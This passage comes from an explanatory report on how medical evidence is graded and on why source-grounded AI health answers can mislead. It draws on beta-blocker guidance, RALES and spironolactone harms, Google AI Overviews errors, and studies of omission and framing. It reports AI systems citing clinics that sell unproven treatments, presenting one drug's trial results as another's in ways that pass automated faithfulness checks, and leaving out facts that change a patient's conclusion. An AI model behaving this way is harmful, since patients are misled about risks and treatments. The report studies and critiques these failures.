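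In January 2014, Cole and Francis published a much larger estimate of 800,000 deaths in Europe. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *les betabloquants en preoperatoire font encore polemique* reports that the *European Heart Journal* withdrew the article within 48 hours for editorial review. An NEJM blog gave the same projection as 160,000 excess deaths a year.

Cardiologists at the journal replied in an editorial, which the European Society of Cardiology summarized in *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014). They pointed out that one large trial, POISE, dominated the meta-analysis and gave a very high dose immediately before surgery, which the guideline did not recommend. Starting with a low dose several days earlier might work differently. They also cited a large registry that supported the drugs, at least outside vascular surgery, and noted that only one of Poldermans's papers had been retracted.

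The Imperial group had already answered part of this. They calculated that the POISE dose was equivalent to 75 mg a day of the ordinary drug, which is not an unusual dose. They also argued that the main evidence for building up the dose slowly came from the DECREASE trials. An American review, *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), partly supported each side. It found that starting within a day of surgery prevents nonfatal heart attacks but increases strokes and deaths, and that without DECREASE there is too little data on starting two or more days ahead. It also found a trend toward more cardiovascular deaths in the trials outside DECREASE, and this trend did not depend on POISE.

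Later evidence left the size of the harm uncertain. Reviewers who pooled the trials available by mid-2019 estimated that the effect of beta-blockers ranged from 2 fewer to 13 more deaths per 1,000, and rated the estimate low certainty. So it is not established that the guideline killed hundreds of thousands of people, or that beta-blockers save lives when started this way. The European guideline now advises against starting them routinely, according to The Hospitalist.

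Some warning signs were available before the 2009 guideline. POISE had reported more deaths in 2008, and a meta-analysis published that year had rated the first DECREASE trial at high risk of bias. A reader would have had reason to doubt the recommendation after checking the evidence behind it, but not after checking only who published it. Even a careful rater could not have found the fabrication from the published reports, though, because a report of a fictitious trial can describe excellent methods.

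### Objections to GRADE

GRADE has weaknesses that matter if it is to serve as the standard that attribution scores lack. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that several studies found low agreement between people using RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in trials. Review teams also set different thresholds, with one team classing a study as high risk if it had a single serious flaw and another requiring three. Nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias, and Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone ever will.

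Their answer is partly a simpler tool with six core items, which few people have used yet, and partly openness. A team that states its threshold and its reasons lets readers see where they would have decided differently. In the worked example above, the choice between 5 and 10 deaths per 1,000 moves the rating by a level. Readers can disagree with that choice if they can see it, which is harder to do with a bare statement that "studies show" a benefit.

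Critics also complain that GRADE rates too much evidence as low, particularly in fields such as nutrition, where long randomized trials are difficult. The 2019 review of beta-blockers covered 83 randomized trials and nearly 15,000 patients. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for one of the seven main outcomes, low for five and very low for one. If almost all evidence is rated low, the rating may not help a reader choose.

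However, a low rating describes how much is known, which may be little. In this case, the reviewers found that more than half of the trials did not adequately report how they randomized patients. Observational evidence can also receive a higher rating when an effect is dramatic, as with adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, which needs no randomized trial. Low certainty doesn't rule out acting, because deciding what to recommend is a separate step in which harms, costs and preferences also count.

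*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter to *The BMJ*, raises the more troubling objection that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. A grade can become another mark of reputation. The beta-blocker recommendation also had a grade, the highest available in the society's own system.

### How well models judge certainty

A model could in principle do some of this work itself, by reading the retrieved studies critically instead of repeating their conclusions. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called MedEvidence. Its 284 questions are based on the conclusions of 100 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international organization whose volunteers assess all the studies on a question. Each asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome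 with another. The model receives the studies that the Cochrane reviewers used, but not the review, and must choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

DeepSeek V3, the best of 24 models, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose, often answering "no difference" instead.

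Confusing "no difference" with "uncertain effect" can hurt someone. "No difference" means that researchers found the treatments about equally good, while "uncertain effect" means that either could be better. A patient who reads that there is no difference between two treatments might reasonably pick the cheaper or more convenient one, even though the evidence can't rule out that it is worse.

Every model got wrong a question about whether COVID-19 infections in schools were higher or lower when pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case took daily tests instead of isolating for ten days. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing the only study and its rate ratio of 0.96. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many test results for staff were missing and the confidence interval was wide. The model had access to the full text of the study but mentioned neither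 problem. It also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. A careful attribution judge might have caught that substitution, but would not have caught the failure to mention the two problems with the evidence.

All 24 models also answered incorrectly when asked whether the stimulant methylphenidate reduces fatigue. DeepSeek V3 answered that it does, because the only study found a significant fall in fatigue among patients on the drug and a nonsignificant fall among those on placebo. The Cochrane reviewers had concluded that there was no difference. A significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in the other do not show that the groups differ, so a model can summarize each result accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

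Polzak and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the certainty the Cochrane reviewers had assigned to the evidence, and they conclude that models lack skepticism toward weak studies. This is plausible, but the trend could also arise because the "uncertain" and "insufficient" answers cluster among the low-certainty questions. A model that avoids those answers will do badly there whether or not it detects flaws in the studies. Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when all the studies agreed with the reviewers' answer and 41% when none did. That comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself classified which studies agreed.

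Telling the models to consider quality did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, the prompt told the model to act as a Cochrane author and record each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. The weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. However, the prompt's table of evidence levels ranked studies mostly by design and did not take the model through GRADE's five reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that fuller instructions would fail.

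MedEvidence also doesn't penalize a model for turning "may" into a definite claim. The annotators recorded the correct answer as "lower" whether Cochrane reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome or "reduces" it. For a patient deciding whether to accept a treatment's side effects, that difference could matter more than several points of accuracy.

Cochrane abstracts often state the certainty of the evidence beside each result, so a system that retrieves the review instead of the trials can report the rating without repeating the reviewers' work, and an attribution judge can check that the answer includes it. This would have corrected the answers about schools and methylphenidate, but not the beta-blocker advice in 2012, when the wrong recommendation had the top grade. A system that relies on grades therefore also needs to check the date of each grade and whether the underlying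 trials are still considered reliable.

### When the source only looks reputable

So far the sources have at least been medical journals and professional societies. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cells, a field with serious research and many clinics selling unproven treatments. The questions included whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism or cerebral palsy. The 540 queries, tested from five cities, produced 5,025 links. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), about half of the links led to research institutions, 23.4% to for-profit businesses selling treatments, and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

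Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, says the chatbots present information as established, with "a little link to a supporting source that appears reputable". A clinic's page can show doctors in white coats, refer to trials and use research terms. It can also say outright that a treatment works, so it matches a confident answer more closely than a cautious review does, which makes it easy for a model to cite.

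Of the for-profit links, 17.3% went to clinics offering applied behavior analysis, an autism therapy that is unrelated to stem cells and that nobody had asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related search results.

The percentages count links, so they don't measure how often the answers endorsed what the clinics were selling. A chatbot might link to a clinic while warning against it. Still, the products differ too much for the web alone to explain it. For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. All six products got the same questions, so developers can evidently do a lot to keep sellers out of the citations.

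## Applicability to the person, the drug and the question

Even a sound trial in a good journal is evidence about particular people who took a particular treatment. Anyone who infers that an answer is safe because it is grounded in sources assumes that this evidence also applies to the person asking. It often does, but the citation looks the same when it doesn't. The reader sees an accurate report of a real trial and has to notice without help that its patients had healthier kidneys than the person asking or, in the worst cases, took a different drug.

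### How GRADE compares evidence with a question

Indirectness is GRADE's term for poor applicability. Raters judge it by comparing the population, intervention, comparison and outcome in their question with what actually happened in the studies. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) note in *Core GRADE 5* that this can differ from what the investigators planned. For example, investigators may hope to enroll all kinds of patients but end up with only those at low risk.

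A mismatch in population can develop after the trials are over. In 2020 and 2021, randomized trials showed that certain monoclonal antibodies, including sotrovimab, reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants became dominant, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized them much less well. Nobody had run a trial in patients with the new variants. The guideline panel judged the old trials to be very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the antibodies. The trial reports were still accurate, so the sentence "Sotrovimab reduces deaths from COVID-19" would still have received a perfect attribution score.

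The intervention can differ when many people in a trial never receive it. Investigators in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomly assigned more than 84,000 people to be invited to a screening colonoscopy or not. The invitation reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. But many of those invited never went, and in Poland only 33% did. In a further analysis focused on Norway, the estimated reduction for people who did go was 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000.

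A health ministry planning a screening program needs the first estimate, while a man deciding whether to have a colonoscopy needs the second. The second is more open to bias because people who accept an invitation may already be healthier. An AI system could give the man either number and cite the trial accurately.

A poor comparison can make a treatment look better than it is. In eight trials of newer antipsychotic drugs, the comparison group took 20 mg of haloperidol a day, well above the recommended dose. Guyatt and colleagues explain that the high dose exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage in side effects. The claim that a newer drug "causes fewer side effects than haloperidol" would be faithful to such a trial, but the trial did not test the choice facing a patient whose doctor would prescribe a normal dose. Of 453 later-stage trials of cancer drugs that Chinese review boards authorized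 between 2016 and 2021, 13.2% also made a poor comparison, giving the comparison group a treatment that was not the best available.

Finally, investigators may have measured a surrogate outcome, which stands in for something that patients care about. In people with end-stage kidney disease, disturbed blood levels of calcium and phosphate can lead to fractures and heart attacks. Early trials of new treatments measured these levels rather than fractures. Guyatt and colleagues suggest lowering certainty in the evidence by two levels for such a remote surrogate, and perhaps by one for bone density, which predicts fractures better.

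### When a difference matters

Raters lower the certainty for a mismatch only if they judge that the effect is likely to be substantially larger or smaller in the situation they care about. They then take off one level, or sometimes two, mostly for surrogate outcomes. When studies include both old and young patients, raters can compare the results in the two groups. If nearly all the patients were young, raters have to reason from biology or from similar diseases, which Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge is less secure.

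Most differences between patients probably don't matter, because relative effects seldom vary much with age, ethnicity or other illnesses. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in men, it probably prevents about a quarter of them in women too. This is a good reason to think a well-sourced answer usually applies to its reader. A system that refused to apply a trial's results to anyone who couldn't have joined the trial would also do harm, by withholding treatments that work.

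Evidence from other populations can give more certainty than evidence from the population in question. One review team asked whether mechanical heart valves cause more bleeding than biological valves in patients on dialysis. Mechanical valves, unlike biological ones, require long-term treatment with a blood thinner. Studies of dialysis patients gave only very low certainty, so the team turned to five randomized trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other populations. Those trials showed about three times as much bleeding with warfarin as with placebo. Even after lowering the rating for indirectness, the team had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would cause more bleeding.

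A patient experiences a drug's absolute effect, which depends on their starting risk. Suppose a drug triples everyone's risk of a dangerous side effect. A person with a starting risk of 1 in 1,000 gets an extra 2 in 1,000. A person with a starting risk of 3 in 100 gets an extra 6 in 100, which is thirty times as much and could outweigh the drug's benefit. The relative risk is the same for both, but if everyone in the trial resembled the first person, an accurate report would describe the side effect as rare. This is roughly what happened with spironolactone.

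### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

Spironolactone is a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium. ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment for heart failure, also raise potassium. Too much potassium in the blood, called hyperkalemia, can stop the heart.

Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*, reported the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES). They enrolled 1,663 people with severe heart failure, nearly all of them on an ACE inhibitor, and gave them either 25 mg of spironolactone a day or a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of 24 months, because the drug was clearly working. By then 386 of the 841 patients on placebo had died (46%), compared with 284 of the 822 on spironolactone (35%). They estimated that spironolactone reduced the risk of death by 30% (relative risk 0.70, 95% confidence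 interval 0.60 to 0.82). This reduction is larger than the two percentages suggest because the analysis also accounted for when patients died.

Serious hyperkalemia was rare. The article *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* gives the counts as 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo. But the investigators had kept out the people who were most likely to develop it. According to Pfizer's prescribing information, nobody could join with a potassium level above 5.0 mEq/L. The trial also excluded anyone whose creatinine was above 2.5 mg/dL or had recently risen by 25%. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.)

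The RALES investigators tested patients' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. They cut the dose of spironolactone to one tablet every other day for patients who couldn't tolerate one a day. RALES therefore showed the benefit of spironolactone combined with regular blood tests, in people without severe kidney disease.

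#### What happened in Ontario

Doctors quickly began to prescribe the drug more widely. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or older in Ontario, Canada. The main results concern patients who were taking ACE inhibitors and had recently been in the hospital for heart failure:

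| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 (late 2001) |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that in 2001 alone there were 560 more admissions for hyperkalemia than expected (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more hospital deaths (27 to 120). They found no significant fall in readmissions for heart failure or in deaths from all causes.

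The lack of a fall in deaths in Ontario is only weak evidence that spironolactone failed to save lives outside the trial. If the prescription rate is roughly the share of patients on the drug, about 11 or 12 more patients in every 100 were taking it in 2001 than in 1994. Even if it reduced their risk of death by 30%, as in RALES, total deaths in the group would have fallen by only about 3%, which a study like this could easily miss. However, the Ontario figures suggest that the drug caused much more hyperkalemia than a reader of the trial would have expected.

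The UK medicines regulator's notice *Spironolactone and renin-angiotensin system drugs in heart failure* (2016) links this to differences in patients and conditions between the trial and routine practice. Other studies support that explanation. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* describes a US study in which 31% of patients prescribed spironolactone had creatinine or potassium above the RALES limits. *Laboratory monitoring for spironolactone in congestive heart failure* (2006) found that only two thirds of patients on the drug had blood tests for potassium and creatinine.

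The danger to people with kidney disease is considerable. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* compared people with moderate to severe kidney disease who took the drug with matched people who didn't. For every 1,000 people followed for a year, users had about 55 hospital admissions for hyperkalemia and nonusers about 19 (adjusted hazard ratio 3.17, 95% confidence interval 2.41 to 4.17). Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. The UK regulator's notice describes a patient with heart failure, diabetes and chronic kidney failure who was taking spironolactone when a doctor added a low dose of an ACE inhibitor. A few days later the patient went into the hospital with severe hyperkalemia and worsening kidney failure, and died.

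#### The Scottish findings

In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in Tayside, a Scottish region with about 400,000 patients, and didn't find it. Among people on ACE inhibitors who had recently been hospitalized for heart failure, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 patients in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001. Over the same period, the rate of serious hyperkalemia in outpatient blood tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100. Hospital admissions for hyperkalemia stayed very low, with two in the last quarter of 2001.

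Potassium tests among people on the drug doubled between early 1999 and late 2001, and mild hyperkalemia became more common. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that doctors were finding the problem early and dealing with it.

A reader who replied to *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010) disputed the comparison with Ontario. The Ontario patients were all over 65, while the Scottish study included younger people and did not adjust for other differences between patients. The reader also attributed the extra testing to a scheme that paid family doctors for it. The scheme cannot explain the extra testing in the first few years, because it began in April 2004 and the number of tests had already doubled by the end of 2001.

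The reply's best point is that, in the Scottish data, 76% of the heart failure patients who developed serious hyperkalemia had an earlier creatinine level above 220 µmol/L (about 2.5 mg/dL), the level above which RALES excluded people. The two studies differ on how much harm followed the trial, but the Scottish results are what one would expect if the drug is fairly safe with regular blood tests and most dangerous for people the trial excluded.

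Doctors have made this mistake, and an AI system could easily repeat it. Suppose an 80-year-old woman with heart failure and failing kidneys asks whether spironolactone would help her live longer. The RALES abstract is an obvious passage to retrieve, and it supports both "Spironolactone reduces the risk of death by 30% in severe heart failure" and "Serious hyperkalemia was minimal." It omits the trial's limits on creatinine and potassium and its schedule of blood tests, which are both in Pfizer's longer description of the trial. An answer based on the abstract could therefore score 1.0 for faithfulness and still reassure her about hyperkalemia, the risk that makes the drug dangerous for her.

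### The Guardian's examples from AI Overviews

In January 2026 *The Guardian* published an investigation into the health answers in Google's AI Overviews. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, reporters ran health searches and showed the results to charities, medical experts and patient groups. Several reviewers found misleading or incorrect guidance.

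Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that searches for the normal range for liver blood tests returned Google AI Overviews that didn't account for age, sex or ethnicity. Experts warned that the ranges given could differ drastically from the true normal range. According to DRWF's *AI generated health summaries removed*, they feared that seriously ill people would wrongly believe their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

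Laboratories base normal ranges on healthy people's results, which can differ between groups. Suppose a hospital's page gives 50 as the upper limit for a liver enzyme, which is correct for men, but the limit for women is 35 (both numbers are invented). A woman whose result is 45 reads the Overview and concludes that her liver is fine. The Overview may have copied a good page accurately, but the range is for men.

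Another Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect". People with this cancer often struggle to keep their weight up, and Jewell said following the advice could leave a patient too unwell for treatment.

#### Misapplied sources and plain errors

The cited pages would show where the advice about fat came from. If they were about pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas for which doctors often suggest a low-fat diet, the Overview misapplied sound sources. If they recommended that diet for pancreatic cancer, they were wrong. If none of them mentioned a low-fat diet, the Overview invented the advice.

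The origin of the advice about fat is unresolved. Search Engine Journal's account doesn't identify the cited pages, and repeating the search might not recover them, because *The Guardian* found that the same search could produce different summaries from different sources. The cited pages also may not have contained the advice, since about one in nine claims failed the check in Xu and colleagues' audit.

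The liver ranges are easier to classify, and were probably a case of misapplied sources. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that Google's clinicians reviewed the queries *The Guardian* highlighted and concluded that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and had support from high-quality websites. Google didn't say which instances, but the experts' main complaint about the liver ranges was missing context, which fits accurate numbers applied to the wrong people.

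A third example looks more like a plain error. An Overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Athena Lamnisos, who runs the cancer charity the Eve Appeal, called this "completely wrong information".

#### Google's reply

Google disputed the investigation. It told *The Guardian* that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the Overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice, and that the "vast majority" of Overviews were factual and helpful. Some of this is reasonable, since a cropped screenshot can hide a useful caution and a collection of bad examples doesn't show how often bad answers occur.

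However, the complaint about the liver ranges stands even if the sources are reputable and the numbers are accurate. In the invented example, if Google's clinicians had checked the limit of 50 against the hospital's page, they would have found it accurate and well sourced, but the woman with a result of 45 would still have skipped her appointment. Google acknowledged this kind of problem in general terms, saying that it makes broad improvements where Overviews "miss some context".

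Google also removed the Overviews for two of the searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Android Authority points out that the removal covered only specific phrases, so someone who worded the question differently could still get a summary. This matters because 44.1% of medical searches produced an Overview in an analysis by the marketing-data company Ahrefs, cited by Search Engine Journal.

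The British Liver Trust welcomed the removal. In November 2026 the charity, now called Liver UK, joined Cancer Research UK and others in asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information. The signatories want this information to come from "trusted, UK sources" and someone to monitor its effect on patient safety (Liver UK, 2026). British sources would make answers more applicable in one respect, since drug names and health services differ between countries. But a trusted British page can still give a woman the range for men, so monitoring may be the more useful request.

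### Real evidence about the wrong drug

The mismatch is worse when the evidence is about the wrong drug. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studied answers in which a user asks about drug X and the system presents clinical evidence about drug Y as if it were about X. The paper calls this deceptive grounding, although it doesn't require intent to deceive.

Suppose someone asks an AI system how well a newly approved migraine drug works. Its search finds almost nothing about the drug but does find a trial of an older one, in which 40% of patients had half as many attacks. The system replies, "In a clinical trial, 40% of patients had half as many attacks", and links to the trial. A careful human rater using the AIS definition would fail this answer, because in context the sentence is about patients on the new drug. But an automatic judge that compares only the sentence with the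 passage will find a match. Caruzzo and colleagues report that such answers can pass every automated check, with real citations, no hallucinations and near-perfect faithfulness.

One study tested 13 models on a benchmark with controlled conditions. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87%, depending on the model. Extra training on medical text didn't protect models, and the rate among medical and biomedical models reached 86.7%. The researchers chose these conditions to provoke the failure, so the figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. They do show that models differ widely in how easily they make this mistake, and that a developer shouldn't assume a medical model is safer.

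Caruzzo and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped attributing one drug's results to another. All of the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the models made results up. The researchers conclude that both kinds of failure have the same trigger. A model under pressure to provide evidence seems to use another drug's results if they are available and to make results up otherwise.

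A faithfulness check can catch an invented result because no passage contains it, but it can miss a real result applied to the wrong person, drug or question. Giving the model real documents can therefore replace an error the check would catch with one it would miss, which is a problem for the idea that grounding makes answers safe.

Models also mix up drugs when they have no documents at all. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested models on invented drugs with realistic names. Real drug names often have an ending that marks their class, as with the ACE inhibitors ramipril and lisinopril, so an invented name can suggest a real family of drugs. In a sample of 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, about 79% contained information traceable to real drugs. That figure doesn't measure how often models accept invented drugs, because the sample included only answers that did. Most answers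 that accepted an invented drug expressed no uncertainty. So retrieval is probably not the only source of the confusion, although it can supply a genuine citation for it.

#### How often it happens in use

In a RAG system already in use, Caruzzo and colleagues found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs (about 58). The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, likely because less has been written about them, so a search finds more about older, related drugs. Clinicians and patients also know less about new drugs, so they may be less likely to notice when a result belongs to a different drug.

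These rates are for a single system, and not every such answer would hurt someone. Two similar drugs may work about equally well, so a result borrowed from one may happen to be roughly right for the other. But drugs for the same disease can differ in dose, side effects and interactions, and a reader can't tell from the answer whether the borrowed result is right.

True evidence about a related but different question also misleads search agents outside medicine. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that adding such evidence to the search results lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average.

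#### Checking which drug the evidence is about

Caruzzo and colleagues propose a direct remedy, which is to check whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. They compared this entity check with human judgments and report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7%. Recall is the share of failures that the check catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. For 1,000 answers from a system with a failure rate of 7.8%, the figures work out as follows:

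- Failures: 1,000 × 0.078 = 78
- Failures caught: 78 × 0.987 ≈ 77
- Answers flagged: 77 / 0.970 ≈ 79
- False alarms: 79 − 77 = 2

The check would miss about one failure and wrongly flag about two good answers. That is a strong result for a problem that the usual checks miss. Caruzzo and colleagues say that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

The precision would be lower in a system that made the mistake less often. Two false alarms among 922 good answers is a rate of roughly 0.25%. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were failures, the check would still catch nearly all of them but raise two or three false alarms, so about one alarm in five would be false. However, someone would have to review only about a dozen flagged answers, which is little work for catching nearly every failure.

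The entity check can be this accurate because it has both names it needs to compare, the drug in the question and the drug tested in the cited document. The same check would pass an answer that cited RALES to the 80-year-old woman with failing kidneys, because RALES was a trial of spironolactone. To catch the mismatch between her and the trial's patients, a system would need her creatinine level, which she may not have typed and may not know.

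## Omission and framing in accurate answers

An answer can cite sound evidence that applies to the reader and still mislead them by leaving something out. Even if every sentence is true, the reader may reasonably draw a false conclusion from the sentences together. Checking each sentence separately does not test that conclusion.

### How true sentences can imply something false

Suppose a father asks a neighbor late at night where he can buy medicine for his feverish child, and she replies, "There's a pharmacy on the corner." Her answer is true, but he will conclude that the pharmacy is open. If she knows it closed at six, she has misled him. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied meaning a conversational implicature.

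Grice's explanation starts from what he called the Cooperative Principle, that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists the more specific maxims that fall under it. Speakers should try to be truthful and relevant, and should give as much information as the purpose requires but no more. The father's reasoning runs roughly like this:

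1. She told me about a pharmacy.
2. She is trying to help, so the pharmacy must be relevant to buying medicine tonight.
3. It is relevant only if it's open, and she would have mentioned it if she knew it was shut.
4. So it is probably open.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-Gricean theories modify Grice's principles, and relevance theory replaces them with a principle of communicative efficiency. An AI system may not intend to help or mislead anyone, but a reader who treats its answer as a helpful reply will make the same kind of inference.

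A faithfulness score can't register a false implicature, because it counts only the statements in the answer, and "The pharmacy is open" isn't one of them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested how well other methods detect a related problem, facts missing from a summary. They built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary of each pair lacked a particular fact, and tried eight checking methods on them. The best had an AUROC of 0.640. (This is the chance that a method rates a random faulty summary as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

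The researchers' own method changes a fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. It scored 0.825 with the best of four models, but a version adjusted for sensitivity to rewording scored only about 0.6. A user must also specify which fact to look for, and in medicine that is much of the difficulty.

### What Google and Perplexity left out

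Wong and colleagues looked for misleading omissions in two search products, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. They presented the work at a 2025 machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguing a case. With advice from physicians, they wrote 178 queries that a patient might plausibly type:

- 39 queries covered 13 disputed diagnoses, such as adrenal fatigue and wind turbine syndrome. For each diagnosis, one query gave only the name and two asked for the symptoms.
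- 139 queries covered 28 procedures, from mammograms to heart transplants. They asked why the procedure was safe, why it was dangerous and, in up to three wordings, what its complications were.

The researchers collected Google's answers on three days and Perplexity's on one. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its labels.

| Share of answers that mentioned | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
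|---|---|---|
| The dispute, when the query was only the diagnosis | 100% | 100% |
| The dispute, when the query asked for symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Any statistics on how often complications occur | 4% | 5% |
| Benefits of the procedure, when the query asked for complications | 6% | 10% |

Both products could evidently find the disputes, since they mentioned them every time the query was only the name of the diagnosis. But "symptoms of adrenal fatigue" presupposes that adrenal fatigue exists, and many answers left that unchallenged. Linguists call this accommodation, and *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses the idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Someone who has been exhausted for months might read an accurate list of the symptoms attributed to adrenal fatigue, recognize their own, and never get tested for anemia.

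The answers about complications were mostly bare lists. Wong and colleagues suggest analyzing such cases with the Rational Speech Acts framework, which treats implicature as inference about probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks a procedure's complications are equally likely to be rare or common. She also assumes that a helpful source would mention rarity 80% of the time if they were rare, and never if they were common. (These numbers are invented.) When she reads a list that doesn't mention rarity, Bayes' rule gives:

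P(rare | no mention) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

Her confidence that the complications are rare falls from 50% to 17%, although she has read nothing false. She wrongly assumes that the list came from a source that usually mentions rarity. Google's answers left out statistics 96% of the time, presumably whether or not the complications were rare, so the missing statistics are almost no evidence of how common the complications are. She can't detect this pattern from a single answer.

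For the "safe" and "dangerous" queries, Wong and colleagues compared the two lists of cited pages by their Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. Two ten-page lists that share three pages score 3/17, or 0.18, and two that share five score 5/15, or 0.33. So Google's paired answers shared a little under three pages in ten, and Perplexity's a little under five. Some of the difference between paired lists may be ordinary variation, because the researchers don't report how much the lists changed when they repeated the same query.

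The products also took different facts from the same page. One search engine cited a Healthline article on suprapubic catheters, which drain the bladder through the abdomen, both when asked why they are dangerous and when asked why they are safe. The first answer listed a risk of infection, while the second gave a lower risk of urinary infection than with a catheter through the urethra. Both statements can be true, and a patient deciding whether to have the catheter needs both.

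Sometimes a single word was misleading. One answer described a "significant increase" in undiagnosed diabetes. The source reported a statistically significant rise from 10.3% to 11.6%, but most lay readers would take "significant" to mean large.

These queries came from templates designed to expose the problem, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary searches go wrong. The researchers also didn't test what patients concluded from the answers. But labeling errors can't easily explain the drop from 100% to 56%, and statistics were so rare that even a fairly inaccurate judge would have found the same pattern.

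### The double mastectomy answer

One query was "should i get double mastectomy for cancer". The answer included the cited claim that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the possibility of the cancer returning. The source supports that claim, but Wong and colleagues found that it also states that a double mastectomy has no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations.

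The cited line describes what patients want from a double mastectomy, but a woman deciding on her own surgery needs to know whether the operation achieves it. She will assume the line is relevant to her decision and probably infer that removing both breasts makes her cancer less likely to return. For most women, the source contradicts this. She might agree to lose a healthy breast, with a higher risk of complications than from a single mastectomy, for a benefit she won't get.

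An automatic judge would find a passage about patients' reasons and pass the line. A careful annotator following Rashkin and colleagues' instructions would fail it, but only if the retrieved text included the exception.

Adding "although it offers no extra protection unless you have a high-risk mutation" would have fixed the answer. The products could supply such a condition. When asked why a double mastectomy is safe, one product limited its claim to people at very high risk, particularly those with BRCA mutations.

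### Tests of newer models

Wong and colleagues tested products from late 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of their 178 queries on current ones. In the closest later experiment, *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same trial abstracts with a positive or negative version of a question, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" They then used another model to classify the direction of each answer's conclusion.

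A model's two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time when it received the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when it received one positive and one negative question. The wording affected conclusions even though the evidence was identical, but the effect was small compared with the disagreement between two answers to the same question. The effect grew to almost 8 percentage points in longer conversations where the user kept pressing one view. A search product can add to the effect by retrieving different pages for each wording, which this experiment deliberately prevented.

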